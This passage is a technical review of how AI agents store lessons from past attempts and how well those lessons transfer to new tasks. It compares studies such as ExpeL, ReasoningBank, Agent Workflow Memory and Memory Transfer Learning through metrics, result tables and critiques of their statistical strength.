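In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) developed measures that could be used for this kind of scoring. They ran a coding agent on six benchmarks, from short programming exercises to machine-learning research, and stored its attempts in four formats. A Trajectory contains the agent's commands and their output. A Workflow has a goal and a short series of reusable commands. A Summary describes the attempt and explains why it succeeded or failed. An Insight is a short piece of advice with the same three parts as a ReasoningBank item.

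For one measure of abstraction, Kim and colleagues gave a language model an Insight without its source, asked it to infer the original task, and scored how similar its guess was to the real task. A close match means the Insight still contains details of its source. For example, the task would be much easier to guess from "Request the finance-folder role before opening this form" than from "Before any task, secure every access you may need", which contains almost no such detail. The researchers called the 30% of Insights with the closest matches task-specific and the 30% with the poorest matches task-agnostic.

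This has the advantage of scoring each lesson separately, but it measures how hard it is to tell where a lesson came from, which is not quite the same as how widely the lesson applies. "Be careful" would count as highly abstract, though an agent could do little with it. ExpeL's rule about typical usage would probably count as task-specific, because its pan and stove burner show that it came from a household. The labels are also relative, since every Insight came from a prompt that prohibited specific files and details. Even the task-specific group may therefore be fairly general by the standards of Agent Workflow Memory.

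Kim and colleagues' other measure applies to a whole collection of lessons. They embedded each stored text as a point in space, with similar texts close together, and checked whether the points from each benchmark formed a separate group. If lessons from programming exercises and machine-learning research lie in the same region, it is hard to tell from their wording which benchmark they came from.

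The Davies-Bouldin index measures this by comparing the spread of each group with the distance between groups. Let s_i be the average distance of benchmark i's points from their centre, and d_ij the distance between the centres of benchmarks i and j. For K benchmarks, the index is

DB = (1/K) Σ_i max_{j≠i} (s_i + s_j) / d_ij

The formula compares each benchmark with the one hardest to tell apart from it, then averages the results. The value is lower when the groups are tighter and farther apart.

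The Local Inverse Simpson's Index looks at the immediate surroundings of each point. If p_b is the share of a lesson's nearest neighbours that come from benchmark b, then, leaving aside the extra weight that the full version gives to closer neighbours,

LISI = 1 / Σ_b p_b²

This is the effective number of benchmarks in the neighbourhood. It equals 1 if all the neighbours come from one benchmark, 2 if they are split evenly between two, and 6 if all six have equal shares. The two indices can disagree because groups can overlap at their edges even when their centres are far apart.

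Both indices rose as the format became more abstract, meaning that the benchmarks became harder to separate and their lessons more mixed. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, Workflows clustered by benchmark, much as the original task descriptions did, while Insights from different benchmarks were mixed together.

Some of this mixing may be due to style. All Insights have the same three parts and advisory tone, and an embedding can pick up such similarities along with the meaning. More importantly, all six benchmarks involve programming. One published Insight, to write quick, self-contained tests to validate a fix, could have come from any of the six and would mix well with the others, but it is still a programming procedure and would not help with a task such as booking a venue. Neither measure can identify a task-general heuristic unless the lessons come from very different kinds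 of work.

Kim and colleagues also give a formal definition of abstraction. They treat a lesson's embedding as the sum of a part that is the same across domains, z_inv, and a part that is specific to one domain, z_sp, and define the abstraction level as

A = ‖z_inv‖² / (‖z_inv‖² + ‖z_sp‖²)

A lesson with A = 1 would contain nothing specific to its domain. This definition captures the idea well, but the paper uses it in a theoretical model and does not split any real embedding into the two parts, so A does not provide a third measurement.

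### What makes a lesson general?

An agent may write a general lesson because its designers asked for one, because the model already knew the advice, or because the agent's experience pointed to it. Knowing the reason helps predict which lessons an agent will write. If models mostly repeat what they already know, an agent could write advice about permissions after almost any failure, whereas if lessons follow experience closely, it would first have to run into a locked folder.

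The designers' instructions seem to affect how abstract the lessons are. ExpeL and AutoManual both practised in ALFWorld, but under nearly opposite instructions. AutoManual's ten rules include the facts that the microwave works with an egg inside and that the agent can hold only one object at a time. ExpeL's 20 rules include neither, and are mostly general advice such as keeping track of the places already searched. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the systems used different versions of GPT-4 and AutoManual's agent acted by writing programs, which may draw attention to exactly how the environment responds.

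The four formats provide a cleaner comparison, since Kim and colleagues derived them all from the same attempts and used the same model, GPT-5-mini, to write the Workflows, Summaries and Insights. The differences in abstraction must therefore come largely from the format and its instructions. Asking for reusable lessons was not enough by itself to make them abstract. The instructions for Workflows required a "reusable subroutine" but also a list of actual commands, and the goal of one Workflow was to create a single file containing four named functions. The instructions for Insights asked for a few sentences of advice and ruled out specific details, and one Insight was to check that the necessary datasets and model files exist before starting an experiment.

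However, instructions do not fully determine how abstract the lessons are. Insights written under the same instructions differed in how much they revealed about their source. In ReasoningBank's case study, the lessons became broader while the designers' instructions stayed the same. If that progression is real, it must have come from what the agent had done and read.

The influence of the model's prior knowledge is harder to isolate. GPT-4 could have written some of ExpeL's rules, such as "Always double-check your final answer", without reading any trajectories. Zhao and colleagues also wrote ten rules by hand after studying the agent's mistakes on HotpotQA. These are more concrete and mostly concern the search tool. They include that only three actions exist, that the agent should make one search per step, and that it cannot consult users or experts. GPT-4's rules are mostly about how to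 do research. They may be more general because of GPT-4's existing ideas of good practice, or because it was instructed to be general. The agent answered 39% of questions correctly with GPT-4's rules and 32% with the handwritten ones.

A direct test would be to have the model write rules without any experience and see whether they work as well as rules drawn from experience. Zhao and colleagues came close to this when they compared the full ExpeL agent on HotpotQA with two agents that had less to learn from. For one, GPT-4 drew the rules only from the worked examples that every agent starts with. The other practised on the training tasks but had no retries, so it had fewer successes and no pairs of failed and successful attempts to compare.

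The agent with rules from the worked examples did no better than the baseline agent, which had no rules. The agent that practised without retries did significantly better, and the full agent did best. If the rules were just good advice that GPT-4 could already produce without practice, the worked examples should have been enough to elicit it.

The agent without practice had fewer trajectories to retrieve as well as different rules, but the missing trajectories probably explain only a small part of the gap. In a separate comparison on HotpotQA, an agent that retrieved trajectories but had no rules scored 31%, three points above the baseline, while an agent with rules but no retrieval scored 36%. If the rules from the worked examples had been as good as the usual ones, the agent without practice should also have scored close to 36%. So the value of the rules seems to depend on experience.

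Zhao and colleagues do not print the rules from the worked examples, so their level of abstraction is unknown. They may have been just as general as the others but less useful. GPT-4 plausibly knows far more good advice than would fit in a list, and experience may help it choose the advice that addresses this agent's weaknesses.

One of the HotpotQA rules seems to have arisen this way. If several searches fail, the agent should "consider that the answer might be in the observations already made". Zhao and colleagues noticed that the agent then tended to finish with its most probable answer, whereas the baseline agent would answer "Unknown". In one case, the agent with the rule had to name the team that a basketball player nicknamed "Scat" had led to victory in 1939. It went back to an earlier search result about a player named McNatt, assumed he was "Scat", and answered correctly.

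The wording of this rule would suit many kinds of work, but the rule succeeds partly because of how HotpotQA is set up. The agent has only seven steps per question, and "Unknown" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can't lower its score. On an expense report, where a made-up amount is worse than a blank field, the same rule could lead the agent to fill in a figure it should have left out.

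## How much do the lessons help on new kinds of task?

A lesson worded in general terms may not help on other kinds of task. To measure whether it does, researchers could let an agent learn on one kind of task, freeze its lessons, and run it on another kind with and without them. Few published tests are this strict. Some use only one family of tasks. In others, the agent keeps learning during the test, so the lessons that help it may have come from the new kind of task.

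The tests also used models from 2023 to 2025, so their percentages are out of date. A current model would start from a much higher baseline, and it might have less to gain from a lesson or be better at applying one.

### New tasks of a familiar kind

Chen and colleagues tested AutoManual in ALFWorld's households, WebArena's discussion forum, and MiniWoB++, a collection of small simulated web tasks. In each environment, the agent wrote a manual and then used it only in that environment. On ALFWorld, the 134 test tasks also belonged to the same six types that the agent had practised. With GPT-4-turbo, the agent completed 97.4% of them, while a version that kept code and reflections from earlier attempts but had no rules completed 88.1%.

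Most of that difference came from tasks with two objects to put away, where the agent succeeded 90.2% of the time with the rules and 39.2% without them. These tasks vary more than the others because the two objects may be in the same place or in different places, and stored code that worked for one arrangement can fail for the other. So the rules helped the agent with unfamiliar situations, but within a familiar type of task.

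Another experiment gives some evidence of transfer between types of task. Chen and colleagues had the system build either one set of rules for all six types or a separate set for each, and found that sharing rules improved learning. The extra practice behind the shared set came from other types of task, so something from it must have carried over. This may have been little more than facts about the household, such as the rule that an agent can hold only one object, which applies whether the agent is cleaning a mug or heating an egg.

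Dynamic Cheatsheet also stayed within one family of tasks, because it never carried notes from one benchmark to another. But the questions are far more uniform in some of the benchmarks that Suzgun and colleagues used than in others, which provides indirect evidence about how the distance between tasks affects transfer.

The fairest baseline is the same model with the same instructions and an empty sheet. On the 100 puzzles of the Game of 24, GPT-4o went from 19% with an empty sheet to 99% with the retrieval variant. Early on, it had stored a brute-force program that works for every puzzle in the set. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions from biology, chemistry and physics, GPT-4o scored 57.1% with or without notes. On 250 engineering questions, it scored 51.6% with an empty sheet, 51.2% with the retrieval variant and 44.0% with the cumulative one. Suzgun and colleagues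 conclude that the method works well when the questions share a structure.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results don't fit this pattern neatly. It gained little on the Game of 24, from 10% to 14%, because it kept doing the arithmetic by hand. But the retrieval variant raised its score on GPQA-Diamond from 60.1% to 68.7%, and on the engineering questions from 57.2% to 67.6%. For engineering and physics, it had stored short reference guides to the main principles. How widely a lesson helps within a benchmark seems to depend on both what the model writes down and how similar the questions are.

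Both teams also tried passing lessons from one model to another. When GPT-3.5-turbo used the manual that GPT-4-turbo had written for ALFWorld, it completed 86.2% of the tasks, compared with 66.5% when it had only the stored code and reflections. Suzgun and colleagues got mixed results when they gave a larger model's notes to a smaller one, which could not always interpret or refine them. Lessons can therefore transfer to other agents, at least when they do the same kind of work.

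### New requests on the same website

WebArena's designers created many of its tasks from templates, so two tasks may differ only in a detail such as a product name. A workflow from one will then help with the other. To exclude this kind of help, Wang and colleagues picked one task at random from each template, which left 197 tasks, and ran Agent Workflow Memory only on those.

A GPT-4 agent with workflows completed 33.2% of these tasks, and the same kind of agent without them completed 20.5%. On the full benchmark, the figures were 35.5% and 15.0%. Removing the near-duplicates reduced the gain from 20.5 points to 12.7. Some of the reduction may be because the agent had only about a quarter as many tasks to learn from.

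A gain of 12.7 points is still substantial, and it shows that workflows can help with requests that differ in more than a few words. But the agent used each workflow only on the website it came from. A routine for finding a forum on the discussion site helps with many requests there because they all start with the same clicks.

### From answering questions to checking claims

Zhao and colleagues came closer to the strict test. Their ExpeL agent practised on HotpotQA and then moved to FEVER, where it had to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. The search tool and the seven-step limit stayed the same. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 and was given three worked examples of FEVER. It received no trajectories from HotpotQA, only the rules from that practice as condensed by GPT-4.

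| Agent on FEVER | Claims judged correctly | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, an agent that reasons before each action but has no lessons | 63% | 0.4 |
| With rules that GPT-4 adapted without seeing FEVER examples | 65% | 1.7 |
| With rules that GPT-4 adapted after seeing the three examples | 70% | 0.7 |

The two-point gain in the middle row is well within the margin of error. The seven-point gain is not, and it is almost as large as the eight points that the rules alone added on HotpotQA itself. However, most of the seven-point gain appeared only when GPT-4 had seen what the new task looked like.

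This could matter for one of the HotpotQA rules, which is to look for the answer in observations already made. The rule suits HotpotQA, where an agent gains nothing by giving up. On FEVER, the right verdict is sometimes that there is not enough information, so the same rule could push the agent into a wrong answer. A model that had seen a few FEVER examples could have dropped or softened it.

The experiment lacks a control in which GPT-4 writes instructions from the three FEVER examples without any HotpotQA rules. If that agent also scored 70%, the gain would be due to coaching by a stronger model and not to the agent's experience. Rules based only on worked examples did not help on HotpotQA, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the comparison is loose, because the FEVER instructions were in a different format and the agent was told to follow them closely.

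The result is also little evidence of what happens when an agent comes across an old lesson during a new job, because neither FEVER agent received the HotpotQA rules unchanged. A deployed agent with "secure every access you may need" in its memory would normally read those exact words, with no teacher to adapt them to the new job.

### New websites and new domains

Mind2Web has three sets of test tasks, each less like its training set than the one before. The first has 252 new tasks on familiar websites, the second has 177 tasks on new websites in familiar domains, and the third has 912 tasks in new domains, such as social media after practice on shopping. At each step, the agent has to choose the right page element and the right action. Step success is the share of steps where it gets both right, and whole-task success is the share of tasks where it makes no mistakes.

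Wang and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent workflows from the training set. Its step success was 45.1% on familiar websites, 33.7% on new websites and 32.6% in new domains. MindAct, an earlier web agent that also ran on GPT-4, reached 36.2%, 30.1% and 18.6%. The workflow agent's lead was therefore 8.9 points on familiar websites, 3.6 on new websites and 14.0 in new domains. It did not grow steadily with distance from the training set, although Wang and colleagues describe it as growing. MindAct is also a different agent, so some of the lead may come from differences other than the workflows.

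An appendix to the same paper has a more useful comparison, between an agent that learned workflows only from the test tasks as it went along and one that also had workflows from the training set. On familiar websites, the training-set workflows raised step success from 43.6% to 44.5%. On new websites they lowered it from 33.9% to 33.3%, and in new domains from 35.5% to 34.1%. Whole-task success fell in all three settings. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training-set workflows interfered with those the agent learned from the test tasks.

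These differences are small, and chance could account for some of them. But they are in the order one would expect if a workflow is mainly a procedure for one kind of website, and this is a rare comparison in which the agents differ only in whether they have lessons from elsewhere. In new domains, agents did slightly worse with the imported lessons than without them.

Ouyang and colleagues later tested Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank against the same underlying agent without memory, which avoids the problem with MindAct. They gave both systems the same retrieval method, so only the lessons differed. The table shows step success rates as percentages.

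| Test tasks | Model | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar websites | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.3 | 41.0 | 44.9 |
| New websites | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.7 | 31.7 | 33.9 |
| New domains | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.9 | 30.1 | 36.6 |
| Familiar websites | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.4 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| New websites | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.8 | 34.8 | 36.9 |
| New domains | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.0 | 34.4 | 38.1 |

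In new domains, Agent Workflow Memory did worse than no memory with both models, while ReasoningBank did better than no memory in every row. This fits the idea that strategies transfer better than routines, but showing that abstraction is the reason takes a more controlled comparison.

Whole-task success was very low throughout. In new domains, ReasoningBank raised it from 1.0% to 1.6% with Flash, or from about nine tasks to about 15 out of 912. On new websites, it rose from 1.7% to 2.3%, which is roughly one extra task out of 177. Part of the reason is that every step has to be right, so an agent can improve solidly on individual steps and still fail almost every task. If a task had four steps that succeeded independently, raising step success from 31.9% to 36.6% would raise whole-task success from 1.0% to 1.8%.

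The labels in the table may also overstate how far the lessons transferred. A task counts as being in a new domain if Mind2Web's training set does not cover that domain. But ReasoningBank normally learns from the test tasks as they arrive. If it did so here, after a few hundred tasks it would have plenty of lessons from the new domains, and its similarity search would tend to pick those. The gain of 4.7 points with Flash would then show that the agent can learn in an unfamiliar domain as it works there, which is useful but is not transfer from one domain to another.

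Another possible explanation is that almost any text in place of the lessons would improve performance, as tests with meaningless filler suggested for ReasoningBank. This effect would be just as strong on distant tasks as on close ones, so it would look like excellent transfer. The Mind2Web scores alone cannot rule this out, but running the same three sets of tasks with filler instead of lessons could.

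Ouyang and colleagues also varied how many past experiences the agent retrieved on WebArena's shopping site. With Flash, the agent completed 39.0% of the tasks without memory and 49.7% with lessons from the single most similar experience. Adding the second most similar lowered this to 46.0%, and with four experiences it was 44.4%. The researchers suggest that additional experiences bring in conflicts or noise. If adding lessons from less similar shopping tasks already lowers the success rate, lessons from another kind of work would probably have to be unusually relevant to be worth including. But the decline might also come from the amount of text.

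### Tasks that span several websites

Some WebArena tasks require using more than one of its websites. Ouyang and colleagues treat these as a test of whether memory transfers between sites. They report that ReasoningBank beat the strongest baseline by an average of 4.6 points across three models, while Agent Workflow Memory did not improve results and sometimes made them worse.

There are only 29 such tasks, so each one is worth 3.4 points. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 10.3% without memory to 13.8% with ReasoningBank, which means from three tasks to four. Converting the other percentages in the same way gives these numbers of completed tasks, out of 29 in each cell:

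| Model | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank | ReasoningBank, five parallel attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

With ReasoningBank, Flash solved one more task, Pro two more and Claude one more. The average gain was 1.33 of 29 tasks, or 4.6 percentage points. Across all three models, that is nine successes in 87 attempts instead of five.

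Luck could easily produce a difference of this size. At best, ReasoningBank solved every task that the agents without memory solved, plus four more. If memory made no difference, and each of those four tasks was equally likely to favour either side, all four would still favour ReasoningBank one time in 16. The evidence is weaker if ReasoningBank also failed some tasks that the other agents solved. Luck could also explain the apparent harm from Agent Workflow Memory, which amounts to three fewer successes.

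The last column, with 14 successes, is more impressive, because a rise from five to 14 is much harder to explain by luck than a rise from five to nine. The score counts only one of the five attempts, chosen at random, so the extra attempts should help mainly by producing better lessons for later tasks.

So better lessons probably did help with these tasks, but what this shows about transfer depends on where the lessons came from. If the agent kept what it had learned on the individual sites, the result is evidence that lessons about one site help with tasks that combine several. If it had only lessons from earlier multi-site tasks, it was using them on the same kind of task they came from. Even in the first case, an agent that had learned to use the shop's filters could apply that lesson to the part of the task that took place in the shop, without transferring anything to another site.

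### A large shared pool of experience

Most tests of the five systems used lessons from no more than a few hundred tasks. *Agent KB* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined experience from thousands of tasks into a single knowledge base that different agents can use. It drew on about 7,500 tasks from four collections of web-search and knowledge questions for general assistant work, and about 3,000 records of work on code for programming. A language model turned the records into structured entries that describe the problem and an abstract version of the solution, following examples of failures that people had annotated.

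They tested the general part on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, several steps of reasoning and sometimes files. The agent makes a first attempt. A "student" agent then retrieves experiences that could improve the overall plan, while a "teacher" agent looks for mistakes in the attempt and retrieves experiences about those steps. The agent tries again with their advice, without being told whether its first answer was right.

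The number of correct answers rose from 91 to 101 with GPT-4.1 and from 97 to 108 with Claude 3.7, but the baseline agent had only one attempt. Tang and colleagues also compared the agents when both had two attempts and a correct answer on either counted. The gain was then nine questions with GPT-4.1 and ten with Claude, so a second attempt does not explain it.

Some of the gain might have come from the review by two other agents, which could catch mistakes without any stored experience. When Tang and colleagues removed the retrieval step but kept the rest of the system, GPT-4.1 answered 95 of the 165 questions correctly. By that measure, six of the ten additional correct answers depended on the pool, and the other four came from the review and the second try. Six questions is a small gain from thousands of stored experiences, and it comes from a single comparison in which the model sampled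 its answers with considerable randomness.

The net gain also includes losses. GPT-4.1 with the pool corrected 25 of the baseline's errors but got 15 questions wrong that the baseline had answered correctly. For Claude, the figures were 22 and 11. Some of these changes must be due to chance, but bad advice may explain some of the new errors. The gains also came on the easier questions. In the comparison with one baseline attempt, neither model improved on the 26 hardest.

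On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the results were more consistent. Five models each ran with two limits on the number of steps, and the success rate rose in all ten cases, by between 2.3 and 8.7 points. But these agents used experience from other programming work, just as the GAIA agents used experience from other search and reasoning questions. The test measured transfer from one benchmark to another, sometimes with quite different questions, but not whether lessons from fixing code help with research or the reverse.

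One published example shows how specific useful advice can be. The agent has to calculate the distance between two atoms listed in a protein-structure file. Without retrieved experience, it reads the first lines it finds, picks up solvent atoms, and answers 0.961 ångströms. With retrieved experience, it filters out the solvent records, takes the protein's own atoms in file order, checks the distance against known bond lengths, and answers 1.456 ångströms. The advice about solvent atoms would not help an agent file an expense report, though checking a figure against a plausible range might well help.

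## Does abstraction cause the transfer, and which lessons carry over?

ReasoningBank's strategies did better than Agent Workflow Memory's routines on unfamiliar websites, but the strategies differ from the routines in other ways besides abstraction, such as also drawing on failed attempts. To isolate the effect of abstraction, researchers have to turn the same experience into more and less abstract lessons and keep everything else as similar as possible. Two studies from April 2026 come close to doing this.

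### The same attempts in four formats

Kim and colleagues had a coding agent store its attempts as Trajectories, Workflows, Summaries and Insights, and tested how well each format transferred between six benchmarks. LiveCodeBench and Aider Polyglot contain self-contained programming problems. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 involve existing software and command-line tools. In ReplicationBench, the agent tries to reproduce results from astrophysics papers, and in MLGym-Bench, it does machine-learning research.

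When the agent was tested on one benchmark, its memory held lessons only from the other five and it added no new ones, so any benefit from the memory had to come from other benchmarks. For each task, the agent drafted a short plan, and the system retrieved the three lessons most similar to that plan. For Trajectories, the system compared task descriptions instead. GPT-5-mini acted as the agent, judged the attempts and wrote the lessons.

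The published percentages fit a total of 491 tasks, which gives the counts in this table:

| Memory from the other benchmarks | Tasks solved within three tries | Success within three tries | Success on a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 257 | 52.3% | 43.5% |
| Trajectories | 262 | 53.4% | 43.8% |
| Workflows | 264 | 53.8% | 44.9% |
| Summaries | 268 | 54.6% | 45.1% |
| Insights | 275 | 56.0% | 45.4% |

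On both measures, success rises as the format becomes more abstract. Two other models also improved with Insights, DeepSeek V3.2 by 2.6 points within three tries and Qwen3-Coder by 1.8 points. The consistent direction of the results is more persuasive than the size of any one gain.

The gains are small. With GPT-5-mini, Insights added 18 solved tasks out of 491. The largest gain on any benchmark was 8.3 points on MLGym-Bench, which amounts to one task. The scores fit a set of 12 tasks, of which the agent solved eight without lessons and nine with them. Measured by single attempts, the agent succeeded about 28 more times in 1,473 attempts. About 16 of those successes came from ReplicationBench, which covers astrophysics, so most of the evidence for transfer on a single attempt comes from that field.

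The agent also solved more tasks with lessons from other benchmarks than with lessons from the same one. On a subset of three benchmarks with 290 tasks, it solved 174 without memory, 179 with ReasoningBank's lessons from the same benchmark, 182 with Agent KB's large shared pool and 187 with Insights from other benchmarks. However, the Insights pool held 431 lessons and ReasoningBank only 97, so the agent may have benefited from a wider choice.

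The four formats also differ in length and content. A Trajectory adds a long record of commands and output to the prompt, which could distract the agent no matter how specific the record is. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared task-specific and task-agnostic lessons within a single format, Insights. This comparison tests abstraction better because both groups have the same structure and come from the same instructions.

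On the same three benchmarks, the agent succeeded in 53.4% of single tries with task-agnostic Insights and 52.3% with task-specific ones, a difference of only about nine successes in 870 attempts. It scored 51.5% with no lessons and 54.3% with the full pool, so keeping only the most abstract lessons was worse than keeping all of them. Pool size probably contributed to that difference, since success also rose as Kim and colleagues enlarged the pool from a quarter of its full size. Still, the result gives little reason to prefer a small, abstract memory to a large, mixed one.

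Kim and colleagues also present a formal argument that more abstract lessons transfer better. With z_inv and z_sp again standing for the general and domain-specific parts of a lesson m, they model the lesson's usefulness for an unseen task x as

U(x, m) ∝ ⟨e(x), z_inv(m)⟩ − ⟨e(x), z_sp(m)⟩

where e(x) is the task's embedding and the angle brackets measure how closely two embeddings align. They assume that a lesson's embedding has a fixed size, so that general content displaces specific content, and that specific content acts as misleading noise on an unseen task.

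A simplified version shows what follows. Suppose the embedding has length 1 and its two parts are at right angles. If the task aligns with the general part to a degree g and with the specific part to a degree h, both positive, then

U ∝ g√A − h√(1 − A)

where A is the abstraction level. As A rises, the benefit grows and the penalty shrinks, so the best possible lesson has A = 1 and contains no specific content at all.

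The conclusion follows almost directly from the model's minus sign, which means that specific details can only do harm. Yet details from another task can help, such as the advice to ignore solvent atoms in a protein file. Under the model, "be careful" would also score higher than most useful advice. The model is a clear statement of the hypothesis, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

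### What helped the agent solve more tasks

To find out which lessons carried over, Kim and colleagues collected the tasks that the agent failed without memory and solved with Insights. GPT-5 then sorted these rescued tasks by how the lessons had contributed. Only 5.5% of the contributions were algorithmic strategies, such as a particular way of searching through possible solutions. The other nine categories concern ways of working:

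- **Routines:** making small changes and checking each one, and exploring the existing code before editing it.
- **Checks:** writing tests, handling unusual inputs and avoiding known mistakes.
- **Fitting the environment:** coping with missing packages, editing files safely, respecting the interfaces of existing code and following the rules for submitting an answer.

In one example, the agent had to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. Without memory, it changed one file and failed. With memory, it retrieved an Insight about writing quick tests to validate a fix, which came from a LiveCodeBench problem. It referred to this Insight in its reasoning, edited a different file and succeeded. The testing habit may have helped, but the Insight contained nothing about which file to edit, and the agent might have found the right one on another try without memory.

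The same doubt applies to the whole classification, because some tasks would have gone from failure to success by chance, and GPT-5 could still find a plausible contribution for a lesson in the prompt. The low share of algorithmic strategies is partly a result of the design. The instructions for writing Insights ruled out specific details, so few Insights are likely to have contained an algorithm, and the agent could not use lessons from LiveCodeBench when working on other LiveCodeBench problems.

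The scores on each benchmark give some evidence, independent of GPT-5's judgement, that the lessons mainly helped the agent work in an unfamiliar environment and did little to help it solve the programming problem itself. Within three tries, the agent solved 47 of 100 Aider Polyglot problems both with and without Insights, and went from 91 to 93 on LiveCodeBench with them. LiveCodeBench left little room for improvement, but 53 Aider Polyglot problems remained unsolved. The other 16 additional tasks solved with Insights came from the four benchmarks where an agent has to deal with existing files, tools or data.

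### From an easier task to a harder one

*When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) studied agents that practise on one kind of task and then move to another. The tasks came from ALFWorld and BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms where agents look for objects and open doors. In ALFWorld, the easier task was to put an object somewhere, and the harder one was to put a clean object there, which usually meant washing it first. In BabyAI, the easier tasks were to go to an object, pick one up or open a door, and the harder task was to find an object.

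Each kind had 200 practice tasks and 100 test tasks. One version of the agent stored raw trajectories, while the other stored about three insights from each attempt. For each new task, the agent retrieved the best match from memory, either one trajectory or the set of insights from one attempt. The backbone model was Qwen-Plus.

Hu and colleagues measure *forward transfer*, which is the effect of earlier practice on a later kind of task. For practice on A followed by practice on B, it is

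FWT(A→B) = Acc_B(∅→A→B) − Acc_B(∅→B)

Acc_B is the success rate on B's test tasks, and ∅ is an empty starting memory. Both agents practise on B, but only one has practised on A first. The formula therefore measures whether lessons from A help an agent that also has lessons from B, rather than comparing lessons from A with no lessons at all.

For example, an ALFWorld agent with raw trajectories succeeded on 80.5% of the cleaning tasks after practising only on cleaning, but on 71.0% when it had first practised on the easier placing tasks. The earlier practice made it worse, giving a forward transfer of 71.0 − 80.5 = −9.5 points. The table gives all four results for the harder tasks.

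| Harder task | Stored experience | No memory | After practice on the harder task only | After practice on both tasks | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Raw trajectories | 54% | 80.5% | 71.0% | −9.5 |
| ALFWorld | Insights | 54% | 65.5% | 72.0% | +6.5 |
| BabyAI | Raw trajectories | 49% | 53.5% | 46.0% | −7.5 |
| BabyAI | Insights | 49% | 46.0% | 55.0% | +9.0 |

Each success rate with memory averages two runs on 100 test tasks, so chance could easily account for a difference of about five points. The formats differ by more than that, 16 points in ALFWorld and 16.5 in BabyAI, and in the same direction both times. This is reasonable evidence that earlier experience interferes less with a new task when the agent stores it as insights.

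That does not always make insights the better choice. In ALFWorld, 15 of the 16 points come from the lead that raw trajectories had when agents practised only on cleaning. After practice on both tasks, the agents finished almost level, at 72% with insights and 71% with raw trajectories. The agent with insights finished clearly ahead only in BabyAI, at 55% against 46%. A developer whose agent does one kind of task would have good reason to keep the trajectories.

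One ALFWorld case shows how a raw trajectory can interfere. The agent had to put a clean bowl in the fridge, and retrieved a successful trajectory in which the bowl did not need cleaning. It found a bowl on the dining table, reasoned that the table was clean and so the bowl probably was too, and failed the task by putting the bowl in the fridge unwashed. The agent with insights washed the bowl first and succeeded, as did an agent that had practised only on cleaning.

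This kind of interference affected mainly the tasks that the agent most needed help with. Without memory, it solved 54 of the 100 cleaning tasks. On those, earlier practice on placing raised the success rate of the agent with raw trajectories by 4.6 points. On the other 46, it lowered the rate by 26.1 points. Weighted by the number of tasks, the two changes add up to the overall loss:

0.54 × 4.6 − 0.46 × 26.1 ≈ −9.5

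When the agents moved from the harder task to the easier one, it made little difference whether they used raw trajectories or insights. In ALFWorld, forward transfer was −0.5 points with raw trajectories and −2.5 with insights. In BabyAI, it was +7.0 and +7.5, respectively. Hu and colleagues suggest that an agent can still get the bowl into the fridge by following a trajectory with an unnecessary cleaning step, but not one that lacks a necessary step.

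*MetaDecomp* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from stored procedures. It compared agents with and without access to their procedures on eight benchmarks. The procedures helped when they covered most of what a new task required, did harm when they covered only part of it, and made little difference when they covered little of it. The placing trajectory is an example of partial coverage, because it includes everything except the cleaning. Abstraction may help in such cases by removing the misleading sequence of steps, even if it adds nothing useful.

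The insights in this study are also less general than their name suggests. One from ALFWorld is to check countertops and tables first, because bowls and cups are most often there. That is useful in many households, but not for other kinds of task, such as filing an expense report. Another was that an agent could clean an object only after arriving at the cleaning station. This helped the agent wash a cloth correctly, but the placing tasks involved no cleaning, so the insight presumably came from practice on the cleaning tasks. In that case, little or nothing may have carried over from the placing tasks except less interference.

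Abstraction alone did not determine whether transfer was positive. In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues had all the agents store insights but varied how they stored and retrieved them. The table shows the results on the harder tasks.

| How the agent used its insights | ALFWorld, final success | ALFWorld, forward transfer | BabyAI, final success | BabyAI, forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
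| One set per past attempt | 72.0% | +6.5 | 55.0% | +9.0 |
| Stored separately | 53.0% | −2.0 | 47.0% | +15.0 |
| Stored separately, with a new search every four steps | 78.0% | −1.5 | 45.5% | −2.5 |

The agent with the highest forward transfer, 15 points, finished below the 49% success rate it would have achieved without memory. Practice on the harder task alone had reduced its success rate to 32%, so it had a lot to regain. The agent with the best final result in ALFWorld had slightly negative forward transfer. High forward transfer can therefore mean that earlier lessons were useful or that the agent was using its later lessons badly, and readers need the success rates to tell which.

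### Can a lesson be too abstract?

Several other studies from 2026 suggest that abstraction helps up to a point. In *Learning How to Remember*, Liang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write lessons and kept the model that used them fixed. Their system stored lessons at two levels of abstraction. A detailed lesson might describe how to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, while an abstract one would cover cooling any item and putting it in any container.

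An agent in BabyAI succeeded on 16.67% of the tasks without lessons, 13.54% with detailed lessons from ALFWorld and 17.71% with abstract ones. These figures fit 16, 13 and 17 successes in 96 tasks, so the agent completed one more task with the abstract lessons and three fewer with the detailed ones. The order agrees with the April studies, but the gain is far too small to show that abstract household lessons help in a grid world, and even the abstract lesson about cooling is still a household procedure.

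The ability to write lessons transferred better than the lessons themselves, so general knowledge about what makes a good lesson seems to be useful even where the old lessons are not. After the small model learned to write lessons in ALFWorld, the lessons it wrote from attempts in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, raised the agent's score there from 19.2 to 27.4. A lesson-writing model trained in ScienceWorld raised it to 29.2. The benefit was smaller in the other direction. The model trained in ScienceWorld raised the agent's ALFWorld score from 56.3% to 61.2%, compared with 71.6% for a model trained in ALFWorld.

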